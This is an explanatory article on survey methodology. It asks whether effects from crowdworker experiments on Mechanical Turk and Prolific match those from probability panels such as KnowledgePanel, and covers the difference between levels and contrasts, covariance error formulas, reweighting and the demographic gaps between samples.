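# Whether effects found in crowdworker samples replicate in representative population samples

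## Two kinds of sample and two kinds of result

In a survey experiment, researchers give respondents different versions of a question, or different texts to read before it, and compare the answers. Political scientists, psychologists and sociologists use these experiments to study what changes people's opinions and moral judgments. Many recruit crowdworkers, people who do small tasks for pay on an online platform. Others use a population sample, which a survey organisation selects at random from a defined population, such as US adults, so that it can weight the answers to represent that population. Population samples cost far more, but crowdworkers differ from the general public in ways that nobody can fully list, so researchers who use the cheaper sample need to know whether their effects would also appear in a population sample. When researchers ran the same experiments on both kinds of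 sample in large paired replications, the effects mostly appeared in both, even where average answers differed.

*The Generalizability of Survey Experiments* (Mullinix, Leeper and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment from late 2012 that put the same moral question to both kinds of sample. The population sample had 593 US adults, and the crowdworker sample had 1,005 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a task platform then popular with social scientists. The question was whether a city "should or should not allow the Aryan Nation", a white-supremacist group, "to hold a rally". Before answering, some respondents read a plain description of a hypothetical rally, while others read an argument that stressed free speech. They all answered on a seven-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from 0 (definitely should not allow) to 1 (definitely should allow).

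| Average support for allowing the rally | Plain description | Free-speech argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population sample | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

(Rounding explains why the last difference is 0.17 and not 0.16.)

In each column, the workers were more willing to allow the rally than the public was, by 0.08 after the plain description and by 0.09 after the argument. An estimate of US adults' tolerance based on the workers would therefore have been too high. Across each row, the free-speech argument raised support, by 0.15 in one sample and 0.17 in the other. The standard errors of those two increases, which measure how far chance alone tends to move an estimate, were 0.04 and 0.02, so chance could easily have produced the gap between 0.15 and 0.17.

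The figures 0.44 and 0.52 are levels, meaning the average answer, or the share of people choosing an answer, in one condition or to one question. The figures 0.15 and 0.17 are contrasts, meaning the difference in answers between two conditions or two items within the same sample. For example, if the same people rate how wrong it is to lie to a friend and to steal from a shop, the difference between the two average ratings is a contrast.

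In the rally experiment, chance decided who read the argument. This random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, temperament and every other trait, including those nobody measured. If their answers then differ by more than chance would explain, the argument caused the difference. A treatment effect is a difference between randomly assigned conditions, interpreted as the effect of what the researchers varied. The contrast between lying and stealing is not a treatment effect, because nobody assigned participants to conditions.

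Random selection determines who takes a survey, and random assignment determines which version each person sees. An ordinary opinion poll uses random selection but gives everyone the same version. An experiment on crowdworkers uses random assignment, but the participants selected themselves. An experiment on a population sample uses both random selection and random assignment.

### How Mechanical Turk recruited and paid people

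Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in late 2005 to sell human labor for tasks that computers then did badly, such as identifying objects in photographs or transcribing audio. It was named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human chess master hidden inside. According to *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026), the tasks came to include surveys, content moderation and AI training, and the platform once had more than 500,000 workers signed up.

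Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* describe how workers joined the site and got paid. A person applied for an account with a name, an email address and a country of residence, and Amazon reviewed the request within three business days. The worker then chose a task from a list, finished it before a timer ran out and submitted it. The requester, the customer who had posted the task, had 30 days to approve or reject the work. The worker was paid once the requester approved it, and Amazon took no part in the decision.

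Like other requesters, researchers posted their questionnaires at a set price, and workers chose whether to take them. Mullinix and colleagues paid $0.50 for the session that included the rally question. Researchers could also restrict who was eligible. *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* (2018) reports a set of replications from 2015 that paid $1.00 for five to ten minutes and admitted only US residents whose earlier work requesters had accepted at least 95 percent of the time.

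Workers selected themselves into the sample by joining the platform, choosing this task from the list and finishing it. The researchers did not draw names from a list of US adults and could not say how likely any given adult was to be included. People also joined the platform for particular reasons. Kauffman, who came to it in 2015 after a serious illness and relied on it as a full-time job, described typically low pay and a workforce that included single parents, caregivers and people with disabilities, who needed flexible work and faced barriers to ordinary employment. These circumstances might well be related to moral and political views, and a researcher who records only age, sex and education will miss them.

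Mechanical Turk stopped taking new customers on July 30, 2026, and shut down on September 30, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026). Researchers now recruit on other platforms, such as Prolific, where people also sign up to take part in studies for pay. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,159 adults from Prolific each judged two everyday dilemmas. The sample was 50.4 percent men and 49.5 percent women, which is close to the balance in the general population. But these people still volunteered, and a sample can match the public on sex and still differ from it on religion or politics. The replications by Mullinix and colleagues and those in *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* used Mechanical Turk workers, so applying their results to Prolific requires a further assumption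 that the two workforces are similar enough.

### How a probability panel recruits

The population sample in the rally experiment came from KnowledgePanel, a standing group of people who have agreed to take online surveys. Knowledge Networks started the panel in 1999 (Pew Charitable Trusts, 2023). GfK later ran it, and it now belongs to Ipsos (both are research firms), so older papers refer to the same panel under different company names. It had 60,000 members according to Ipsos' *Panel Book* (2026).

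People can join KnowledgePanel only by invitation, according to Ipsos' *KnowledgePanel* page. Ipsos selects households from a US Postal Service file that covers every delivery point in the country. Each quarter, it draws a random sample of addresses from that file and mails each household a letter, a reminder postcard and then another letter, as *KnowledgePanel® A Methodological Overview* describes. In the version that Ipsos (2021) presented, the first packet also included two dollars in cash. About five weeks after the first mailing, callers telephone the households that have not replied, if they can match a landline number to the address. Ipsos provides a device and a free connection to households without internet access, which an online panel would otherwise exclude. Before 2009, the company recruited by dialling random telephone numbers. It switched to addresses to reach groups that the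 telephone method covered poorly, such as young adults.

For each study, Ipsos draws a sample from the panel and emails those members, usually with no more than one survey a week. It rewards them modestly, partly through raffles and sweepstakes. Members can ignore an invitation, but they cannot browse a list of surveys or volunteer for one on a favourite subject. A worker on Mechanical Turk could take many surveys in a day and skip any that looked dull or badly paid.

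Ipsos weights the answers in two stages. The first corrects for differences in people's chances of selection. The second corrects for differences in who responded, by adjusting the sample until it matches known population figures. For example, if adults under 30 make up 20 percent of the population but only 10 percent of the respondents, each of their answers counts roughly twice. Mullinix and colleagues used such weights for the population sample and left the Mechanical Turk answers unweighted, as researchers usually did.

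The panel still represents the country imperfectly, because many invited households never join and some members drop out. Ipsos (2026) cited a 2023 comparison in which the panel's results differed from outside benchmarks by 3.3 percentage points on average. Ipsos, which sells the panel, calls this low bias. The difference is small enough for most purposes, but it should worry a researcher trying to detect a two-point difference between the public and some other group. Mullinix and colleagues cautioned that rising non-response makes it harder to claim, for any sample, that random selection alone guarantees accuracy. The population sample is still the better standard for levels because it begins with a random draw from a nearly complete list, and researchers can at least partly identify and correct its departures from that draw.

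### TESS and the price of a study

Much of the evidence on crowdworkers exists because of Time-sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS), a programme funded by the US National Science Foundation. Since 2001 social scientists have sent TESS their proposals for survey experiments. Reviewers assess them, and TESS runs the successful ones on a population sample at no charge to the researcher. It keeps costs down by pooling the expenses of separate studies, according to the award abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants. TESS accepted only 11.2 percent of proposals in 2013 and 14.4 percent in 2014. It used KnowledgePanel in those years, and since 2016 it has used AmeriSpeak, a probability panel belonging to the research organisation NORC. More than 120 TESS studies have run on AmeriSpeak, according to NORC's *Time-Sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences (TESS)*.

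The researchers who proposed a TESS study have exclusive use of its data for a year, and then the data become public. Anyone who wants to compare samples can then take an experiment that has already run on a population sample, with its exact wording and results, and pay only to repeat it on crowdworkers. Mullinix and colleagues did this, and so did *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk*.

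In 2015 Mullinix and colleagues estimated that a typical TESS study cost about $15,000 and that the same study with a comparable number of Mechanical Turk workers cost about $500. A TESS study averaged 1,200 respondents, or $12.50 each, while the researchers paid Mechanical Turk workers about 40 cents each per experiment. Those prices no longer apply. The platform is gone, and the researchers already expected views on fair pay for workers to change. But the thirtyfold difference in cost largely explains why so much of the experimental literature of the 2010s relies on crowdworkers, and why a graduate student turned down by TESS would have gone to them next.

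Crowdworkers also supplied many of the human answers that researchers use to judge language models. A common way to test a model's moral judgment is to give it scenarios that people have already judged and score how closely its answers match theirs, which are called the human reference. Part of the reference in *When to Make Exceptions* (2022) came from 360 Mechanical Turk workers, who in January 2018 earned $0.60 each for judging a story about interfering with someone else's property. The researchers varied the sum of money offered in the story and put 60 workers in each condition. The reference in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) is far smaller, with choices from 31 participants, 24 of them women, and five people judging each dilemma. If a model's score depends on matching the level of the human answers, a different group of people could have produced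 a different score for the same model. The evidence on contrasts is relevant when the score depends instead on whether the model's answers shift as people's do when the story changes.

### What each kind of sample estimates

Treatment effects have a standard notation. For a person *i*, let *Y*ᵢ(1) be the answer that person would give after reading the free-speech argument, and *Y*ᵢ(0) the answer the same person would give after the plain description. The effect of the argument on that person is

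*τ*ᵢ = *Y*ᵢ(1) − *Y*ᵢ(0).

Each person reads either the argument or the plain description, so no one can observe both of that person's possible answers. Because assignment is random, each group's average answer estimates what the average would have been if everyone in the study had read that version. The difference between the two group averages therefore estimates the average of all the individual effects.

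That average depends on which people it covers. The sample average treatment effect is the average of *τ*ᵢ over the people who took part. The population average treatment effect is the average over everyone in a defined population at a given time, whether or not they took part. In the rally experiment, the workers' figure of 0.17 estimates the sample average treatment effect for 1,005 Mechanical Turk workers, and the weighted figure of 0.15 estimates the population average treatment effect for US adults in 2012. The same distinction applies to levels. The workers who read the plain description gave an average answer of 0.52, while 0.44 is an estimate of the average answer US adults would have given after reading it.

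*Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* adds that the population figure deserves priority only when the researcher wants to know about the population. Someone designing a website for crowdworkers would do better with the figure for crowdworkers. Most social scientists, though, want to draw conclusions about people in general, and random assignment within a crowdworker sample is not enough for that. Random assignment makes 0.17 a sound estimate for the workers, but to treat it as an estimate for US adults, a researcher has to assume something about how people who never signed up would have responded to the argument.

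## Why a difference between conditions can carry over when the average answer does not

A crowdworker sample can misstate the public's average answer and still give the right treatment effect, because the two errors have different causes. The average is wrong if the people who join would have answered differently from everyone else even without the treatment. The effect is wrong only if the treatment changes their answers by a different amount than it would change other people's. *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* illustrates this with a hypothetical unmeasured trait, U, that is related to both people's willingness to take surveys and their political attitudes. A sample with an unusual amount of U gets the average wrong. It also gets the effect wrong if U changes how strongly people react to the treatment.

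### The two errors as covariances

Give each person *i* in the population a number *w*ᵢ, which is that person's chance of being in the sample divided by the average person's chance. Someone twice as likely as average to take part has a *w* of 2, someone who would never join has a *w* of 0, and the average of *w* over the whole population is 1. People with a high *w* turn up more often, so the sample's average answer tends towards the population average of *w*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ(0), where *Y*ᵢ(0) is again the person's answer without the treatment. Subtracting the true average leaves a covariance:

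error in the level = average of *w*ᵢ*Y*ᵢ(0) − average of *Y*ᵢ(0) = Cov(*w*, *Y*(0)).

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together, negative when one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero when there is no such tendency. Bethlehem (2009), in *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?*, derives the same result in slightly different notation. For experiments, Miratrix, Sekhon and colleagues (2017), in *Worth Weighting?*, give the matching formula, with the individual effect *τ*ᵢ in place of the untreated answer:

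error in the effect = Cov(*w*, *τ*).

The second formula follows from the first. The sample's average answer under the treatment has an error of Cov(*w*, *Y*(1)). The effect is the treated average minus the untreated average, so its error is the error in the treated average minus the error in the untreated average. If these two errors are equal, they cancel. In the rally experiment, the workers were more tolerant than the public by nearly the same amount in both conditions, so subtracting one average from the other removed almost all of that difference.

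Two samples differ by a constant shift if the difference between their average answers is the same size for every item and condition. They differ by an uneven shift if it is larger for some items or conditions than for others. A constant shift cancels out when two conditions are compared within each sample. This does not depend on random assignment, so it also cancels out when two items are compared. Suppose crowdworkers rate every act half a point less wrong than the public does. The gap between their ratings of lying and stealing is then the same as the public's. If they are more lenient only about lying, the gap changes.

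The number of respondents appears in neither formula, so a larger sample does not reduce either error. Bethlehem gives the example of 21minuten.nl, a Dutch website where about 170,000 people filled in a questionnaire within six weeks in 2006. They were about 1.3 percent of Dutch adults, so very large differences in *w* were possible. He calculated that the error in an average could, at worst, be 13 times as large as in a random-sample survey with a 70 percent response rate. He also describes the vote for the 2005 Dutch Book of the Year, where 72 percent of more than 90,000 online voters chose a new translation of the Bible. Bible societies and a Christian broadcaster had campaigned for it, so people who favoured it were far more likely to vote.

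### A worked example

Suppose that 60 percent of a population is religious and 40 percent is secular, while a crowdworker sample is 30 percent religious and 70 percent secular. Without any treatment, 30 percent of religious people and 70 percent of secular people approve of some practice, whether or not they are crowdworkers. Approval is then 46 percent in the population (0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 70) and 58 percent in the crowdworker sample (0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 70).

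Suppose some respondents now read an argument in favour of the practice. The table shows the result under three assumptions about whom the argument persuades.

| | Population | Crowdworkers | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval without the argument | 46% | 58% | +12 |
| Effect if everyone moves by 10 points | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Effect if religious people move by 20 and secular people by 0 | 12 | 6 | −6 |
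| Effect if religious people move by 20 and secular people by −10 | 8 | −1 | −9 |

The covariance formulas give the same errors. Religious people have a *w* of 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and secular people have a *w* of 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. The error in the level is 0.6 × (0.5 − 1) × 30 + 0.4 × (1.75 − 1) × 70 = −9 + 21 = 12 points. When everyone moves by 10 points, the error in the difference between conditions is −3 + 3 = 0.

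With only two groups, the error is the difference in the samples' composition multiplied by the difference between the groups. The share of religious people differs by 30 percentage points between the samples, so a 40-point gap in approval between religious and secular people produces a 12-point error in average approval, and a 20-point gap in how far the argument moves them produces a 6-point error in the effect. The error is therefore larger for whichever quantity varies more between the groups. On many moral and political questions, religious and secular people start far apart, but a given argument may move both by similar amounts.

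A critic who objects that the workers in a crowdworker experiment are young, secular or liberal therefore also needs a reason to think that these traits change the response to that particular treatment. *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* draws the same conclusion.

The direction of an effect carries over more easily than its size. An average effect always lies between the smallest and largest group effects, so an argument that raises approval in every group also raises average approval in any mixture of those groups. The direction can reverse only when the argument raises approval among some people and lowers it among others, as in the last row.

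Miratrix and colleagues checked this logic by simulating a population of 10,000 people whose untreated answers were strongly related to their chance of selection. They ran 10,000 experiments, each on 500 of these people. When the treatment moved everyone by exactly 30 points, the unweighted estimates averaged 30.01. When the effect also varied with the chance of selection, the true average effect was 32.6, but the unweighted estimates averaged 40.4 and their 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 30 percent of the time.

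### Two ways for effects to match

Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018), in *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, distinguish two reasons a crowdworker sample and a population sample can produce the same effect. Everyone may respond to the treatment in much the same way, so it hardly matters who takes part, or people may differ in how strongly they respond (effect heterogeneity) but in ways unrelated to who ends up in the sample. A match between the two samples does not by itself show which explanation applies.

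Both explanations can produce the 10-point match in the table. Under the first, the argument moves each group by 10 points. For the second, suppose the argument moves people by 20 points if they have a friend affected by the practice, and not at all otherwise. If half of the religious people and half of the secular people have such a friend, and having one doesn't affect whether someone becomes a crowdworker, the average effect is again 10 points in both samples. The covariance is also zero if two differences happen to offset each other, for example if the crowdworker sample has too few religious people and too many young people, and the argument moves both groups more than it moves others.

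If everyone responds alike, a sample of students, pensioners or workers on another platform would have shown the same effect. If responses vary, the match depends on how that platform recruits, and it could fail elsewhere. The average would also be an unsafe guide to any one group, since people with an affected friend moved by twice the average and the rest did not move. Coppock and colleagues compared effects within subgroups to find out which explanation fits real experiments, and their evidence favours the explanation that people respond alike.

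### When reweighting repairs a mismatch

If a known trait changes the effect, the trait is called a moderator, and researchers can correct for it. They measure the trait in the crowdworker sample, estimate the effect separately for each group, and average the group effects, weighting each by the group's share of the population rather than its share of the sample. In the third row of the table, a researcher who had asked the crowdworkers about religion would find an effect of 20 points among the religious and 0 among the secular, and would calculate 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0 = 12, the correct figure for the population.

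Correcting an effect requires adjusting for fewer traits than correcting an average answer. To correct an average answer, the researcher must adjust for every trait related to both joining the sample and the answer. *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) shows that a difference in averages between conditions requires adjusting only for traits that change the effect and are more common in one sample than in the other. A trait that shifts answers by the same amount in both conditions can be left out.

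Reweighting by religion still assumes that religious crowdworkers respond to the argument as religious people in general do. Suppose instead that half of the religious people in the population are devout, and that the argument moves them by 30 points and the other half by 10. The average effect for religious people is still 20, and the effect in the whole population is still 12. But if only a fifth of the platform's religious workers are devout, the effect among religious workers is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 points, and the raw effect in the crowdworker sample is 0.3 × 14 = 4.2. Reweighting by religion raises this to 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, which is still 3.6 points too low. A researcher who never asked about devoutness could not detect this shortfall from the data.

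Some traits that could change how people respond to a treatment are rare outside the platform. Mechanical Turk workers often completed dozens of academic surveys in a week, and critics worried that they would guess what a researcher wanted to find. If practice changes the response to a treatment, weighting by age, sex and education will not remove its influence, and the sample may contain no unpractised respondents who could be given more weight. Miratrix and colleagues describe an extreme case in which only people susceptible to the treatment take part. The estimated effect is then too high, and there might be no measured trait that would reveal the problem. They regard claims about the population from samples like Mechanical Turk as "rather tenuous", and wrote their advice on weighting mainly for firms that recruit panels and supply weights.

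Weights also make estimates less precise, because a few heavily weighted people can dominate the average. If the effect is the same for everyone, there is no bias for the weights to correct. Miratrix and colleagues analysed 92 comparisons from experiments on party politics that they had run through YouGov, an online survey firm. Weighting increased the standard errors by 32 percent on average and cut the number of statistically significant effects from 65 to 52. The researchers found no evidence that the weighted and unweighted effects really differed.

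In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) tested how well such adjustments work. They used data from two projects, one of them on moral judgment, in which many laboratories had run the same studies, with 680 studies at 65 sites in total. For each pair of sites, they used one site's data to predict the other's result, adjusting for traits such as age, gender, education, income and political ideology, and compared the prediction with the actual result. The 95 percent prediction intervals contained the actual result less than 95 percent of the time, and the adjustment did not reliably bring the estimates closer to it.

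Jin and colleagues then split the gap between two sites into a part due to measured traits and a part that remains among people with the same measured traits. In the example of the devout, those parts are 4.2 and 3.6 points. On a standard scale, the unmeasured difference was usually no larger than the measured one. A researcher could therefore use the measured differences between two sites to judge roughly how much an effect might differ between them. But these laboratories were all trying to run the same study in the same way, and Jin and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold when the method of recruitment changes. Paid volunteers and a random sample of the public are recruited differently, so the pattern is of limited use for comparing them.

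### Levels near the end of a scale

A sample can get the average answer wrong and still get the effect right. But when answers are near the end of a scale, the average limits how large the effect can be. If 95 percent of a group already approves, no argument can raise its approval by 10 points.

Statisticians often describe this with log-odds. The odds of approval are the share who approve divided by the share who do not, so 50 percent approval means odds of 1 and 90 percent means odds of 9. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They have no upper or lower limit, which makes them convenient for representing an underlying inclination to approve. Adding 1 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 2.72. In a group that starts at 50 percent approval, this raises the odds from 1 to 2.72 and approval to 73 percent, a gain of 23 points. In a group that starts at 90 percent, the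 same increase in log-odds raises the odds from 9 to 24.5 but approval only to 96 percent, a gain of 6 points.

The distortion is small in the middle of the scale. If the argument adds 1 to everyone's log-odds in the religious and secular example, approval rises from 30 to 54 percent among the religious and from 70 to 86 percent among the secular. The average effect is 21 points in the population and 19 among the crowdworkers, even though their initial approval levels differ by 12 points. If the practice were more popular, with initial approval of 60 percent among the religious and 95 percent among the secular, the levels would be 74 percent in the population and 84.5 percent among the crowdworkers. That gap is slightly smaller than before, but the same argument would now have an effect of 13 points in the population and only 8 among the crowdworkers. A researcher could easily conclude that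 the crowdworkers were harder to persuade, when the effect was smaller only because their approval was already closer to 100 percent.

Which group responds more can even depend on the measure. Rohrer and Arslan (2021) simulated a company whose mentoring programme reduced resignations from 4.5 to 1.1 percent among remote staff and from 46.0 to 32.1 percent among on-site staff. The reduction was much larger for on-site staff in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4) but larger for remote staff in log-odds (1.46 against 0.59). Both comparisons are correct, but Rohrer and Arslan argue that the right one to use depends on the decision at hand, and a company that wants to prevent as many resignations as possible should look at percentage points.

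Rating scales can also hide a treatment's effect. On a seven-point scale, people who strongly approve and people who approve even more strongly must both answer 7, so the scale can't record a treatment that strengthens their approval. Rohrer and Arslan show that this can make a treatment appear to work differently in two groups when it does not, and that the distortion grows as the groups' average answers differ more. They recommend statistical models that account for the limits of the scale.

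The odds ratio for a whole population need not be an average of the odds ratios in its subgroups, so reporting every effect in log-odds would not solve the problem. Colnet and colleagues give an invented example in which a drug multiplies the odds of an outcome by almost exactly the same factor in men and in women, yet the factor for both sexes together is quite different. Differences in percentage points do average across subgroups, and the covariance formula for effects relies on this. A practical precaution when comparing samples is to check first whether the answers in either one are close to the top or bottom of the scale. If they are, a mismatch in effects may come from the scale itself, and a treatment with no visible effect in one sample may still have one in the other.

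### Treatments, outcomes and settings

The argument so far concerns only who takes part. Coppock and colleagues place it within an older framework called UTOS, which stands for units (the people in the study), treatments (what the researchers vary), outcomes (what they measure) and setting (where and when they do the study). A result carries over from one study to another if all four are the same, or if any differences do not affect it. In paired replications, both samples see the same texts and questions online, so only the units differ.

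A perfect match between crowdworkers and the public would therefore show that the same text, shown on a screen in a survey, changes the public's answers to the same question by the same amount. In the rally experiment, each of the other three elements could still differ outside the survey. Residents might hear the free-speech argument from a politician they distrust (a different treatment). They might have to vote on a permit instead of giving a rating (a different outcome), and they might hear opponents of the rally reply (a different setting). *Generalizing from Survey Experiments Conducted on Mechanical Turk* describes the long-standing criticism that a message's effect on survey answers may fade quickly, and that in a real campaign the other side's message may cancel it out. Using a random sample of the public does not resolve that criticism, because its members read the same text in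 the same artificial conditions. Time is also part of the setting, so even an effect found in a population sample may not hold years later.

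## Surveys of who crowdworkers are and how their moral attitudes differ

Researchers have asked crowdworkers and population samples the same questions to find out which traits are unusually common or rare among crowdworkers, and how much their opinions differ from the public's. They usually compare crowdworkers with respondents to the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of a population sample of US adults, conducted around each presidential election.

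### Age, education, religion and politics

*Evaluating Online Labor Markets for Experimental Research* (Berinsky, Huber and Lenz, 2012) provided the model for these comparisons. It compared the answers of 551 US Mechanical Turk workers, each paid 50 cents for a ten-minute survey in February and March 2010, with answers from the face-to-face 2008 American National Election Studies (ANES) survey. *Online volunteer laboratories for human subjects research* (Strange, Enos and colleagues, 2019) made the same comparison using about 700 workers and the 2012 ANES. *Online panels in social science research* (Chandler, Rosenzweig and colleagues, 2019) analysed another 446 workers, all of whom had passed a short vocabulary test.

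| Measure | Comparison | Mechanical Turk workers | ANES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | Berinsky and colleagues | 32.3 | 46.6 |
| Average age | Strange and colleagues | 37.8 | 47.3 |
| Average age | Chandler and colleagues | 36.5 | 49.6 |
| Average years of education | Berinsky and colleagues | 14.9 | 13.5 |
| Average years of education | Strange and colleagues | 14.9 | 13.6 |
| No religion | Berinsky and colleagues | 41.8% | 26.9% |
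| No religion | Strange and colleagues | 40.0% | 21.3% |
| Atheist or agnostic | Chandler and colleagues | 39.2% | 13.4% |
| Democrat | Chandler and colleagues | 44.2% | 33% |
| Republican | Chandler and colleagues | 19.7% | 29% |
| Liberal, to any degree | Chandler and colleagues | 56.2% | 36.2% |
| Conservative, to any degree | Chandler and colleagues | 22.3% | 35.8% |

The workers were younger, better educated, less religious and more liberal than the public. Only 4.3 percent of the workers in Chandler and colleagues' sample were 60 or over, against 32.6 percent of the ANES sample. The workers included more liberals mainly because they included more moderate liberals. A smaller share of workers than of ANES respondents called themselves extremely liberal (12.8 against 14.8 percent) or extremely conservative (4.3 against 12.0 percent).

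In the 2010 survey, crowdworkers differed from the public less in party than in ideology, so a researcher who checked only party would have underestimated how much their politics differed. On a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative, the workers averaged 3.39 and the public 4.24. On a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican, the averages were 3.48 and 3.70.

Some of these differences changed over time. Women made up 60 percent of the workers in 2010 and 48 percent in Strange and colleagues' sample, and the average age rose by more than five years, but the share without a religion hardly changed. Strange and colleagues also surveyed unpaid volunteers at an online laboratory run from Harvard, most of whom had heard of it through social media. Of these volunteers, 43.9 percent had no religion, slightly more than among the paid workers. The secular skew may therefore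 come from who likes to take academic surveys online and have little to do with pay.

The size of a gap also depends on the benchmark. Berinsky and colleagues' second benchmark was an internet panel that Knowledge Networks had recruited for the ANES in 2008 and 2009 by dialling random telephone numbers. In its unweighted results, only 13.1 percent of people had no religion, so the workers look 29 points more secular than the public by this benchmark, compared with 15 points by the first.

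These figures describe one trait at a time, but *Who are these people?* (Huff and Tingley, 2015) compares crowdworkers with respondents to the Cooperative Congressional Election Survey on combinations of age, gender and race. Combinations matter because a sample can have the right shares of women and of Black respondents but still contain hardly any older Black women.

### Prolific and other newer platforms

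Researchers can recruit a "representative sample" on Prolific with an extra step when setting up a study. Prolific says this sample matches the national population on age, sex, and either ethnicity or political affiliation, and that everyone in it is still a Prolific user.

*Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* reports a survey from November and December 2024 of 1,510 US adults recruited through Prolific and another 1,099 recruited through Ipsos and other commercial panels. Unlike KnowledgePanel, these panels do not select people at random, but the researchers matched their sample to the census on six traits, including education and income. The Prolific sample matched the census well on age and sex, but on other traits it resembled the old Mechanical Turk samples. Thirty-six percent were non-religious, against 22 percent in the commercial panels. They were also more liberal on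 average, scoring 2.83 against 3.14 on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. Fewer than 1 percent had left school without a diploma, compared with 10 percent in the panels, and only 6 percent had incomes of $100,000 or more, compared with 39 percent in the census.

The widest recent comparison is *Representativeness and response validity across nine opt-in online samples* (2026), which gave the same questionnaire to 13,053 people between June 2022 and November 2023. It compared nine samples, from sources such as Prolific, Connect (CloudResearch's platform), Lucid and Mechanical Turk, with the 2020 ANES. Lucid and Forthright, which fill quotas for demographic groups, came closest to the public in both who the respondents were and what they thought. Their respondents were also less careful than those on Prolific and Connect, possibly because about 70 percent of them answered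 on a phone, compared with fewer than 10 percent elsewhere. More attentive samples thus tended to be less representative. Two simple attention checks at the start of the survey improved answer quality without making the samples noticeably less representative.

### Which questions show the largest gaps

Berinsky and colleagues also asked about six policies. The table gives the percentage in favour of each.

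| Policy | Mechanical Turk workers | Internet panel | ANES 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional ban on same-sex marriage | 15.6 | 30.7 | not asked |
| Prescription drug benefit for seniors | 63.5 | 74.8 | 80.1 |
| Path to citizenship for illegal immigrants | 38.1 | 42.7 | 49.1 |
| Universal health care | 47.8 | 41.7 | 51.0 |
| Higher taxes on incomes above $200,000 | 61.2 | 55.4 | not asked |
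| Higher taxes on incomes below $200,000 | 6.2 | 7.1 | not asked |

These gaps varied in size and direction across issues. The workers were half as likely as the panel to support a ban on same-sex marriage, but the two groups had almost the same views on taxing ordinary incomes. The workers favoured a path to citizenship less than the public did, although a sample with so many liberals might have been expected to favour it more. They were also less keen on the drug benefit, which is easier to understand given their average age of 32.

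Some of these differences may be due to when the surveys took place. The crowdworkers answered in early 2010, after a long public fight over President Obama's health care plan, while the other two samples answered in 2008 and 2009. Berinsky and colleagues mention age and changed political circumstances as possible reasons for the gaps on the drug benefit and same-sex marriage.

The unevenness also distorts comparisons between policies. Support for universal health care exceeded support for the marriage ban by 32 points among the workers but by only 11 points in the internet panel. Different policies appeal to the young, the secular and the well educated to different degrees, so the composition of the sample affects each answer differently. In the rally experiment the shift was almost constant, probably because the question stayed the same and only the text before it changed.

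The later surveys fit this account. Chandler and colleagues compared their Mechanical Turk workers with 534 people from Prime Panels, a service that pools market research panels. Panel members also volunteer, but they are more religious. In the study, 80.0 percent of them believed in God, compared with 58.5 percent of the workers. The workers were clearly less opposed to abortion. (The question was part of an experiment on thinking about God's views, which failed on Mechanical Turk.) The samples did not differ significantly in their support for political equality. Religious and secular Americans disagree about abortion far more than about whether every citizen should have a say in politics.

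Chandler and colleagues also asked about capital punishment, same-sex marriage, affirmative action and several other disputed policies. On these questions as a whole, the workers were less conservative than the Prime Panels respondents. The Prime Panels respondents were in turn less conservative than the ANES sample, even though the two groups were about equally religious (59.4 and 58.9 percent Christian, respectively).

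Attitudes to AI are harder to predict from politics or religion. In the 2024 comparison, 57 percent of the Prolific sample supported a ban on developing sentient AI, compared with 66 percent of the commercial panels. Prolific users were less likely to think that sentient AI already exists (11 percent compared with 17) and more likely to think it possible (41 percent compared with 35). The Prolific sample was also more liberal and included more vegetarians, yet it expressed less moral concern for AI, so the direction of a gap on one moral topic does not reliably predict its direction on another.

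### How much of a gap adjustment removes

By a rough calculation, the difference in how many people had a religion can explain at most 10 of the 15 points between the internet panel's support for a ban on same-sex marriage (30.7 percent) and the workers' (15.6 percent). In the panel, 13.1 percent had no religion, compared with 41.8 percent of the workers. Religion would matter most if nobody without one supported the ban. In that case, support among the panel's religious members would be 30.7/0.869 = 35.3 percent, and a panel with as many nonreligious people as the worker sample would have shown 0.582 × 35.3 = 20.6 percent support overall. The remaining 5 points must come from age, ideology, the passage of time, chance or other differences between the samples.

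Adjusting for more traits at once removes more of the difference between crowdworkers and the public. In *The Demographic and Political Composition of Mechanical Turk Samples*, Levay, Freese and Druckman (2016) compared workers' political attitudes with those of respondents to the 2012 American National Election Studies (ANES). Many of the gaps shrank considerably when they controlled for easily surveyed characteristics, and they found little sign that workers differed from the public in deeper ways that surveys can't measure.

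The AI survey's results were very different. Its researchers used an Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which estimates how each trait relates to the answers and then calculates how far apart the two samples would be if they differed only in those traits. On the index of moral concern for AI, the commercial panels averaged 2.94 and the Prolific sample 2.51. Traits such as age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI explained 4.3 percent of that gap, or about 0.02 out of 0.43. On an index of how much mind people attribute to AI, the panels averaged 45.6 and Prolific 40.6, but based on the measured traits, Prolific users would be expected to score about 2 points higher than the panels. Adjusting for those traits would widen the gap from 5 points to about 7.

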